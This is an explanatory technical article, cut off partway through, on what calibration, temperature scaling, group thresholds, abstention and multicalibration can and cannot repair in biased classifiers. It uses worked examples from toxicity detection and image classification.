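# What calibration, group thresholds and abstention can and cannot repair in a biased classifier

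## How a classifier's scores become decisions, and where bias can enter

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, chest x-rays into healthy and diseased, or online comments into toxic and acceptable. Developers train a classifier with an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of labelled examples. A classifier with high average accuracy can still make several times as many mistakes on one group of people or inputs as on the rest, and researchers then call it biased.

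Retraining may help, but it takes data, money and access to the model, and a hospital or newspaper that bought its classifier from a vendor often lacks at least one of these. Post-hoc adjustments are appealing in such cases because they change a trained model's outputs without changing the model. An operator can rescale the outputs to match observed frequencies, give each group its own cut-off, or withhold a decision when the model's confidence is low. These adjustments can use only the information that training has already put into the outputs, which limits what they can repair.

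### From a comment to a decision

Toxicity detection is a convenient example. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. The team worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, an online service that scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. It closes after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The Jigsaw team also released Civil Comments, a dataset of 1.8 million comments from online forums. Crowd workers rated every comment for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, also marked which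 identities (religions, genders, races and so on) the comment mentions. About 8% of the comments count as toxic.

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 of these comments. One test comment includes the sentence "His skin is white like the Clintons." Its label, based on the human ratings, is benign.

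The network first turns the comment into a logit $z$, a raw number with no fixed range. A sigmoid function then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and large positive logits give scores near 1. The Clintons comment received a score of 0.91, which corresponds to a logit of about 2.3. (Surana's network produces one logit per label, and the difference between the two plays the part of $z$.)

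Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision. At 0.5, this comment counts as toxic. Talk, a comment system for news sites, has a default threshold of 0.8. According to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* page, a commenter whose text exceeds the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version also exceeds the threshold, it goes to a moderator instead of being published. A harmless remark about skin colour that scored 0.91 would trigger this process.

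With abstention, the system decides only when its confidence clears a chosen level. Cases below that level go to a person, or nobody acts on them. Surana computes confidence as the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so scores of 0.91 and 0.09 carry the same confidence, one in "toxic" and the other in "benign", and a score of 0.5 carries the least. With the level at 0.9, the system still decides the Clintons comment wrongly, which is a confident error. Raising the level to 0.95 would make the system abstain on that comment, but also on every other comment with a score between 0.05 and 0.95.

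### Counting the errors

The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign comments that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so reducing false alarms this way usually means missing more toxic comments. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if both rates are the same in every group.

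Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. Scores are calibrated if 80% of the comments with a score of 0.8 are toxic, and likewise at every other value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for the predicted label $\hat{Y}$ and its confidence $\hat{P}$ as $P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p$. No finite dataset has enough cases at each exact value to check this directly. They therefore sort the cases into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

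$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of cases, $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence in the bin and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct predictions. With only two labels, the average score for "toxic" can replace $\mathrm{conf}$, and the observed share of toxic comments can replace $\mathrm{acc}$. Suppose 100 comments fall into two bins. The first has 60 comments with an average score of 0.10, and 15% of them are toxic. The second has 40 comments with an average score of 0.80, and 60% of them are toxic. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

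Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all cases, so a large error in a small group barely changes it. If a group makes up 1% of the comments and its scores are 0.4 too high, it adds at most 0.004 to the overall ECE. To measure that group's calibration, an evaluator has to compute ECE on its members alone.

The two basic quantities for abstention are coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and selective accuracy, the share of those decisions that are correct. A system that decides 700 of 1,000 comments and gets 665 of them right has 70% coverage and 95% selective accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) also defines both quantities for single groups, counting only the group's own cases. This matters because a system with 70% coverage overall can cover only 30% of a small group's cases.

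### Three training methods

Training determines both the order of the scores and their size. The standard method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score for an example $x_i$ moves away from its label $y_i$. Every example counts equally, so large groups dominate the result. The classifier can also learn to use any feature that lowers the average loss, including a spuriously correlated one, which predicts the label in the training data without determining it.

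Civil Comments contains such a correlation. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tabulates a version of the dataset in which 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 7.9% of the others. A model can reduce its average loss by giving somewhat higher scores to comments that mention an identity, which would be correct if it had no other information about them. The harm comes when the identity word outweighs the rest of the sentence, as may have happened with the Clintons comment.

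Reweighting keeps the same loss but gives each example a weight. The developer first divides the data into groups by label and attribute, here four groups of toxic or benign comments with or without an identity mention. Surana's formula for the weight of example $i$ is $w_i = N/(G\,n_{g_i})$, where $N$ is the number of examples, $G$ the number of groups and $n_{g_i}$ the size of the example's own group. On the counts in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' table, a toxic comment without an identity mention gets a weight of about 5.3, because its group has only 12,731 members. A benign comment without one, from a group of 148,186, gets 0.45. All four groups then carry the same total weight, so the weighted share of toxic comments is 50% with or without an identity mention, and toxicity no longer correlates with identity mentions. But the model now fits a weighted dataset in which half of the comments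 are toxic, while the share in the actual data is 11.3%, so there is no longer any particular reason to expect its scores to match real frequencies.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average with a maximum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, choose the parameters that minimize the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

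$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Surana's implementation keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After every batch of examples, it multiplies each weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant. This gradually shifts weight towards the groups on which the model performs badly.

Group DRO at first achieved little on large networks. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image network to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and under ERM its test accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Group DRO also got 41.1% on the worst group. Both models had fitted their training examples almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was near zero and there was nothing left to rebalance. When the researchers stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% under group DRO and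 25.0% under ERM. The gains are smaller on Civil Comments, where Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 61.3% for ERM, 72.0% for reweighting by group and 69.9% for group DRO. Higher accuracy on a group doesn't guarantee that the model gets each of its members right. Surana's reweighted model and group DRO model both gave the Clintons comment a score of 0.99.

### Four sources of error within a group

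The simplest fault is an offset, where one group's scores run too high or too low but are in the right order. Borkan and colleagues detect it with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect order, and 0.5 is what chance would give. Their subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention one identity. Their BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares the group's benign comments with toxic comments from the rest of the data, and it falls when the group's benign comments score too high. Their BNSP AUC reverses the two labels, and it falls when the group's toxic comments score too low.

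An early version of Perspective had a large offset. On simple template sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 and its BPSN AUC was 0.43. Among these sentences, toxic ones almost always scored higher than benign ones, but the benign ones scored higher than toxic sentences about other identities more often than not. The team added training data to even out the share of toxic examples among comments with words like this, and a later version trained with that data had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

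A group-specific threshold can correct the errors that arise when training shifts every logit in one group by the same amount. Suppose that in most of the data benign comments score 0.2 and toxic ones 0.6. In one group of 200 comments, half of them toxic, training has added about 2.8 to every logit, which multiplies the odds by 16. The group's benign comments now score 0.8 and its toxic ones 0.96. A common threshold of 0.5 makes no errors outside the group but flags all 100 benign comments in it. A common threshold of 0.9 clears those 100 but misses every toxic comment outside the group. Using 0.9 for the group and 0.5 for everyone else removes all the errors. To do this, the operator must know which group a comment belongs to when it arrives, which for text requires a separate detection step.

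If some benign comments score higher than toxic ones from the same group, however, every threshold leaves some errors. Borkan and colleagues found lower subgroup AUCs on real comments with human labels than on template sentences. Among short comments that mention homosexuality, the early Perspective model's scores for toxic and benign comments overlapped almost entirely. So the fault that looked like an offset on the templates was largely a ranking fault on real comments.

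In an extreme case, a classifier gives 200 comments from one group the same score of 0.9, but only 100 of them are toxic. Recalibration lowers the score to 0.5, which matches the fraction that are toxic, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on these comments drops from 0.4 to 0. The decisions get no better, because all 200 comments still share one score and any threshold puts them on the same side. A threshold below 0.5 flags 100 benign comments, and one above 0.5 misses 100 toxic ones. Flagging a random half also gives about 100 mistakes, roughly 50 of each kind.

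Before recalibration, the comments score 0.9, so a system that requires a confidence of 0.8 decides all 200. After recalibration they score 0.5, and the same system abstains on all 200. This avoids 100 errors but also gives up 100 correct decisions, and a moderator has to read all 200 comments. The shifted group also had 100 errors on 200 comments at the common threshold of 0.5, so an operator cannot tell from the error rate alone which of the two situations applies.

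When 200 comments share a score but only half are toxic, the model may have missed a pattern in the text that a better model would find. Or the text may not contain enough information to tell the comments apart, as with a sarcastic reply that makes sense only next to the comment above it. Features that carry too little information are a separate source of error. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that more training data does not help where the classes overlap like this, and that one way to understand the overlap is that features are missing.

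*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits the expected error of each group $a$ into three terms, $N_a + B_a + V_a$. The noise $N_a$ is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the given features. The bias $B_a$, in the statistical sense, is the systematic error of a model that does not fit the task. The variance $V_a$ is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set, and it tends to be larger for groups with few examples. If noise differs between two groups, a model can equalize their expected errors only by using more information or by doing worse than the best possible classifier for at least one group. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that the best possible classifier is usually unavailable, so researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly. They can still train a stronger model, or add a feature,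 and see whether the group's errors fall.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies a similar split to abstention. It attributes the shortfall from ideal performance to label noise, a poor fit to the true probabilities, ranking error and the uncertainty of a finite sample. Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the system accepted the wrong cases. For a fixed share of accepted cases, rescaling the scores reduces this error only if it changes which cases have the highest confidence.

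Scores can be well calibrated even when they leave out relevant information, and good calibration can hide a deliberate omission. A bank that scores every applicant by their neighbourhood's default rate may have well-calibrated scores while ignoring income and payment history, which would help it identify reliable borrowers. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) links this kind of strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit by district, and concludes that calibration is only a weak guarantee of equity.

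All of this counts errors against the labels, which may also be biased. Borkan and colleagues list labellers' prejudices as one possible cause of unintended bias, and they warn that their own metrics assume reliable labels. Suppose that 40 of 200 comments are toxic, and that raters also mark as toxic 20 harmless ones written in a dialect they dislike. Scores that average 0.3 then pass the calibration check, although the correct average is 0.2. Thresholds and abstention levels fitted to the same labels inherit the mistake, and an operator cannot detect it from the scores. Asking many raters about each comment averages out careless answers, but not a prejudice the raters share. Detecting a shared prejudice requires some other measurement of the outcome.

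### Where the three adjustments came from

Abstention is the oldest of the three methods. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters and derived the design with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. In 1970 Chow worked out the general relation between errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the resulting rule for two labels. The system answers "positive" if the probability is above $1-c$, answers "negative" if it is below $c$, and abstains in between, where $c$ is the cost of abstaining when a mistake costs 1. With $c=0.2$, the system answers only above 0.8 or below 0.2. The rule is optimal if the scores are true probabilities, but they may not be. In the example, it would label all 200 comments positive at their original score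 of 0.9 and abstain on all of them at 0.5.

Calibration by rescaling goes back to support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier whose output $f$ is not a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, trained the machine first and then fitted a sigmoid, $1/(1+\exp(Af+B))$, where $A$ stretches the outputs and $B$ shifts them. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later fixed an error in Platt's published procedure and supplied an algorithm that provably converges. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reduced Platt's two fitted numbers to one for use on neural networks, and called the method temperature scaling. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced group thresholds as a way to achieve equalized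 odds. Their method takes the score from any existing training process and chooses cut-offs for each group afterwards.

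## Temperature scaling on image classifiers: better probabilities, the same order

By 2017, image classifiers had become much more accurate, but also worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network design from 1998, with a newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was right more often, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

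The training loss helps explain this. Such networks learn by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the score of the correct label. The loss is 0.105 for a score of 0.9 and 0.010 for a score of 0.99. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, but the added confidence may not be justified on new images. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting this loss.

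### Fitting the temperature

If training has inflated all the logits by about the same factor, dividing them by one number should undo most of the damage. With $K$ categories the network produces $K$ logits per image, and a function called softmax turns them into scores that add up to 1. Temperature scaling inserts a division by $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ the scores don't change. A higher temperature pulls them towards $1/K$, and a lower one pushes the top score towards 1.

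To find $T$, the developer runs the network once on labelled images held out from training (5,000 for CIFAR-100). A search then picks the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on these images, while the network stays fixed. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that this search is easy, because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$ and has a single lowest point if the network misclassifies at least one of the held-out images. The paper also shows that the method works without the logits, because raising every score to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect, so a hospital that sees only a vendor's scores can still use it.

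Though simple, temperature scaling cut the ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it cut a 152-layer ResNet's ECE from 5.5% to 1.9%. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which mixes all the logits and fits about 10,000 numbers for 100 categories. It overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 25.5%. A version with a separate factor for each category learned nearly the same factor for all of them. Averaged over all images, then, these networks were miscalibrated mostly because the overall scale of their logits was wrong.

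### Why the order stays the same with two classes

With two classes, the difference between the logits is a single number $z$, and the score $p$ is the sigmoid of $z/T$. Dividing by a positive $T$ doesn't change the sign of $z$, so every case stays on the same side of 0.5. Confidence, the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, is the sigmoid of $|z|/T$, so a case with a larger $|z|$ has higher confidence at every temperature. At 70% coverage, the system refuses the 30% of cases with the smallest $|z|$, which are the same before and after calibration.

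If the operator fixes a confidence threshold instead of a coverage, calibration can still change which cases the system refuses, but a different threshold on the original scores would have the same effect. With $T=2$, requiring 0.8 after scaling refuses the same cases as requiring 0.94 before it. Calibration therefore doesn't improve the combinations of accuracy and coverage available to the operator, but it helps in choosing a threshold, because rules such as Chow's assume that the scores are true probabilities.

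For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot correct an offset. In the earlier example, training had added about 2.8 to every logit for the group, so benign comments scored 0.8 and toxic ones 0.96. With $T=2$ the scores become 0.67 and 0.83, and even with $T=10$ the benign comments score 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 still flags every benign comment.

Platt scaling replaces $z$ with $az+b$, and its intercept $b$ can remove the offset. With $a=1$ and $b=-2.8$, the group's benign and toxic comments return to scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the threshold of 0.5 separates them. Confidence is then higher on the benign comments than on the toxic ones (0.8 against 0.6), which reverses the order before the correction (0.8 against 0.96). The operator has to fit $b$ on this group alone, because subtracting 2.8 from everyone's logits would lower the scores of toxic comments in other groups from 0.6 to 0.09.

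Temperature scaling never changes a predicted label, so it cannot reduce accuracy, which is why developers like it, but it also cannot correct a wrong decision. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that preserves every predicted label, so any linear method that can remove an offset can also change labels.

### Small changes of order with many classes

With three or more classes, temperature scaling preserves each image's predicted label but can change which of two images has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, by Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, gives a three-class example in which one image has the logits (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at $T=1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T=3$. A system that accepts only the more confident image would therefore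 accept the first at $T=1$ and the second at $T=3$.

The reason is that confidence depends on all the losing classes together. If $r_j$ is the exponential of the difference between the logit of losing class $j$ and the top logit, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j} r_j^{1/T}}$$

Every $r_j$ lies between 0 and 1, so raising the temperature moves $r_j^{1/T}$ towards 1. For the first image, two classes are moderately likely compared with the top class, and both gain probability relative to it. For the second, one class is already almost as likely as the top class, so only the other, much less likely class can gain much.

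Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare, because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the two images in the example reach equal confidence at a temperature of about 1.7 but stay swapped at every higher temperature. The number of swaps therefore depends on how many pairs reach equal confidence somewhere between 1 and the fitted $T$, which can only be determined by experiment.

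### Two groups that share one temperature

Suppose a two-class image classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to each of 200 pictures, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. It is right on 90 pictures from group A and 60 from group B. Overall accuracy is 75%, so the best single temperature turns 0.9 into 0.75. The logit for 0.9 is ln 9, which is twice the logit for 0.75, ln 3, so $T=2$.

| | Accuracy | Original confidence | With $T=2$ | With separate temperatures |
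|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Group B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The overall ECE falls from 0.15 to 0 because the two groups' errors cancel. Group A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.15 because its scores are now too low, and group B's falls from 0.30 to 0.15 because its scores are still too high. An evaluator who looks only at the overall ECE would report perfect calibration, even though neither group is calibrated now and group A was calibrated before.

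Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, also warn that subsets of the data can be miscalibrated by different amounts, so a method with a single scaling parameter can make some of them worse. They train a second model to reject part of the data, so that the rescaling only has to fit the rest. The remaining predictions are better calibrated but may be less accurate. For example, the system might reject predictions with a confidence of 0.7 that are right 99% of the time and keep predictions with the same confidence that are right 70% of the time.

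Giving each group its own temperature solves the calibration problem in the example. Group A keeps $T=1$, and group B needs a temperature of about 5.4 to bring 0.9 down to 0.6. The order within each group stays the same, since all of a group's logits are divided by the same number, but the order between the groups changes a great deal. A picture from group B that originally scored 0.99 now scores 0.70, below a picture from group A that scores 0.75.

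This determines who gets an answer. If the system may answer only half of the cases and everyone has the same confidence, it has to choose at random from both groups, and about 75% of its answers are right. With separate temperatures, it answers all of group A and none of group B. Its selective accuracy rises to 90%, but group B's coverage is zero. The system withholds 60 correct answers along with 40 wrong ones, and the new temperature gives it no way to tell them apart.

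If the classifier happens to get all of a small group's held-out cases right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fitted scores move towards complete certainty. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting the temperature go below 1, so that calibration can never make a model more confident. Groups may also overlap, as with women and older people, and a person in both groups then has more than one candidate temperature. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within all such groups at once.

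### The gap to a perfect order

Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless for abstention. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a hypothetical stock-market model that is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but an investor cannot tell which predictions to ignore. Another model is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, yet an investor who ignores every prediction with confidence below 0.5 never acts on a wrong one.

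Rabanser and Papernot measure this quality by comparing a classifier with an ideal one that makes the same predictions but accepts all the correct ones first. If the classifier's accuracy on all cases is $a$, the ideal system has perfect accuracy up to a coverage of $a$, after which it has to start accepting errors. The selective-classification gap at coverage $c$ is

$$\Delta(c)=\min\left(1,\frac{a}{c}\right)-\mathrm{acc}(c)$$

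where $\mathrm{acc}(c)$ is the real system's selective accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right. At 50% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100%, and if 460 of the 500 accepted predictions are correct, the gap is 0.08. At 90% coverage the ideal is only 800/900, or 89%.

The paper bounds the measured gap by a sum of five terms. For two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that case $x$ has label 1, and $\eta_h(x)$ the probability that the model's prediction for it is right. $A_c$ is the set of cases that the system accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^\star$ is the equally large set with the highest $\eta_h$. The terms are:

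- label noise, $E[1-\max\{\eta,1-\eta\}\mid A_c]$, the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted cases
- approximation error, $E[\,|\eta_h-\eta|\mid A_c]$, meant to capture how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones
- ranking error, $E[\eta_h\mid A_c^\star]-E[\eta_h\mid A_c]$, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases
- sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases
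- a remainder for imperfect optimization and for differences between training and test data.

The printed formula for the approximation error is wrong. For an image with a 5% probability of label 1, the best prediction is 0, so the error should be zero. But $\eta_h$ is then 0.95, and the formula gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the model makes the worse prediction, 1, $\eta_h$ equals $\eta$ and the formula gives zero. The bound can therefore fail. If every image is like this one and the model always predicts 1, the true gap at 5% coverage is 0.95, while label noise, approximation error and ranking error add up to 0.05.

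Replacing $|\eta_h-\eta|$ with $\max\{\eta,1-\eta\}-\eta_h$ repairs the formula, because this difference is zero whenever the model makes the best possible prediction. The bound then holds but is loose, because label noise and approximation error add up to the full error rate on the accepted cases, which is at least as large as the gap even before any ranking error is added. The five terms are useful as a list of causes, but they don't show how much of the gap each one accounts for.

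The argument about calibration survives, because it needs only an identity from the same proof:

$$\Delta(c)=\left(\min\left(1,\frac{a}{c}\right)-E[\eta_h\mid A_c^\star]\right)+\left(E[\eta_h\mid A_c^\star]-E[\eta_h\mid A_c]\right)$$

The first bracket depends on the model's predictions and on how predictable the labels are, but not on the model's scores. The second bracket is the ranking error, which depends on the scores only through which cases are accepted. With two classes, temperature scaling changes neither the predictions nor the set of accepted cases, so the gap stays exactly the same.

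With 100 classes it could change, and Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100 with three networks: a small convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-50. They compared the plain softmax score with temperature scaling and with two methods that require different training. Self-adaptive training starts normally, then relabels uncertain training examples and adds an "abstain" class. A deep ensemble averages the scores of five networks trained from different starting points. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, gives these results, with the gap averaged over all coverages:

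| Method | CNN: gap | CNN: ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | WideResNet-50: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

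The contrast is clearest in the small network. Temperature scaling removed 94% of its calibration error but only about 1% of its gap. The ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than temperature scaling but reduced the gap by about a quarter. When the five networks disagree about an image, their averaged confidence falls and the image moves down the order. A single network's score doesn't include this information about disagreement. The ensemble requires training and running all five networks.

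The network's internal features may contain information about its mistakes that its scores lack. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from the 512 numbers it computes just before the logits. On CIFAR-100, the second network developed a large advantage over the ResNet's confidence during training, both with and without temperature scaling. With ensembles and self-adaptive training, the advantage stayed near zero. An operator with access to the features might therefore be able to order the predictions better without retraining the classifier, but one who receives only the scores cannot.

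### Does calibration help a model abstain?

Studies disagree on whether temperature scaling helps identify a classifier's errors. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for this purpose, and that temperature scaling did not help. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found the same of many popular methods, including ones that adjust a trained model. Galil and colleagues tested 523 trained ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved both the ranking of predictions by confidence and selective prediction.

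Both sides measure the order with the AUROC. This is the same AUC used in the toxicity tests, applied to the confidence of correct and wrong predictions instead of the scores of toxic and benign comments. Much of the conflict comes from what they tested. Zhu and colleagues mostly studied methods that change training, which can rearrange the order freely. Galil and colleagues studied one adjustment of finished models. Those models chose among 1,000 categories, so there were many losing classes whose weights could shift.

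In Galil and colleagues' tests, the models whose order improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which makes scores more extreme, while models with a temperature above 1 tended to get a worse order. Overconfident networks, for which Guo and colleagues proposed the method, need a temperature above 1. A possible reason for the difference is that a low temperature makes the closest rival dominate the sum in the confidence formula, while a high one gives more weight to hundreds of remote categories, whose scores may be weak evidence of whether the top choice is right.

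Rabanser and Papernot accept the improvements that Galil and colleagues reported, and similar ones from Cattelan and Silva (2023), but regard them as small and inherently limited. That view fits their own CIFAR-100 results, where the gap changed by at most 0.001. None of this applies to classifiers with two classes, such as toxic and benign, because a single temperature cannot change the order.

Calibration is also an unreliable guide to choosing a model that will abstain well. Across all of Galil and colleagues' classifiers, those that ordered their predictions better by confidence tended to have a lower ECE (rank correlation −0.44). Among 28 models of one family, XCiT, they tended to have a higher ECE (correlation 0.76). Overall accuracy is an unreliable guide too. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage,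 while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

### How label smoothing damages the order

Some training choices, most clearly label smoothing, improve calibration but make abstention worse. Ordinary training uses a target score of 1 for the correct category and 0 for all the others. With a smoothing of 0.1 and ten categories, the targets become 0.91 and 0.01, so pushing the scores all the way to 1 and 0 no longer reduces the training loss.

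Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of label smoothing on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. A 110-layer ResNet had an AUROC of 90.8% after ordinary training and 81.9% with label smoothing. For three other network designs, AUROC fell by between 6 and 8.5 points. Averaged over all coverages, the ResNet's error rate on accepted images rose from 1.0% to 2.5%. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC fell less, from 85.0% to 82.9%.

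Smoothing worsens the ranking mostly among the most confident predictions. Zhu and colleagues also set a threshold that accepts 95% of the ResNet's correct predictions on CIFAR-10, and there it accepts about 45% of the wrong ones with or without smoothing. The large loss of AUROC must therefore come mainly from stricter thresholds. With smoothing, an operator who accepts only the most confident predictions to be safe would find more errors among them than after ordinary training.

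Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that many calibration methods lower confidence until its average matches accuracy, which narrows the gap in confidence between correct and wrong predictions. Label smoothing sets the same target for easy and hard images, so it holds down scores that should be near 1. Some methods did less harm. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowered the same ResNet's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 86.9%, while focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, left it at 90.7%.

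The repair Zhu and colleagues propose also works through training. They look for flat minima, settings of the network's parameters at which small changes barely affect the loss. They expect this search to favour wide margins on correct predictions, because a correct prediction with a wide margin over its rivals should survive such changes. Combining two techniques of this kind lowered the confidence of wrong predictions while largely preserving that of correct ones. The combination also improved calibration and detected errors better than the best earlier method, but developers can use it only if they can retrain the model.

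## Calibrating many groups at once: tests on tables, images and language models

When groups overlap, fitting a separate correction for every combination of attributes is impractical, because 20 yes-or-no attributes give about a million combinations and most of them contain hardly anybody. Multicalibration instead adjusts a single set of scores to be calibrated within each of the overlapping groups.

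Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, in *Multicalibration*, together with an algorithm that adjusts the scores of a finished model. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, write the condition as

$$\bigl|\,E[\,c(X)\,w(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\,]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

for every group $c$ and every score range $w$. Here $f(X)$ is the score and $Y$ is the label, 1 or 0. The factor $c(X)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and $w(f(X))$ is 1 if the score falls in the range and 0 otherwise. The residual, $Y-f(X)$, averages zero wherever the scores are calibrated.

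This expectation, like the overall ECE, is an average over all cases, so errors in small groups have little effect on it. The 2018 algorithm instead measures the average gap within each group and range.

### Finding and shifting the errors

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested this algorithm on a large scale. It works as follows:

1. Divide the scores into ranges of width $\lambda$, here 0.1.
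2. Take one group and one range, and collect the group's members whose current scores fall in that range. Skip them if they make up no more than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of the group, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated gap.
3. Compare their average score with the share of them that is actually positive. If the two differ by more than $\alpha$, add the difference to all of their scores.
4. Go on to the next group and range, using the new scores, until no gap exceeds $\alpha$.

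Suppose a model predicts an illness and gives the same score, 0.35, to 100 younger women, 100 older women and 100 older men. The score matches the illness rate among the younger women and the older men, but 55% of the older women are ill. The operator has listed two groups, women and older people, and tolerates a gap of 0.05.

| | Younger women | Older women | Older men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are ill | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
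| Original score | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| After adding 0.10 for women scored 0.3–0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
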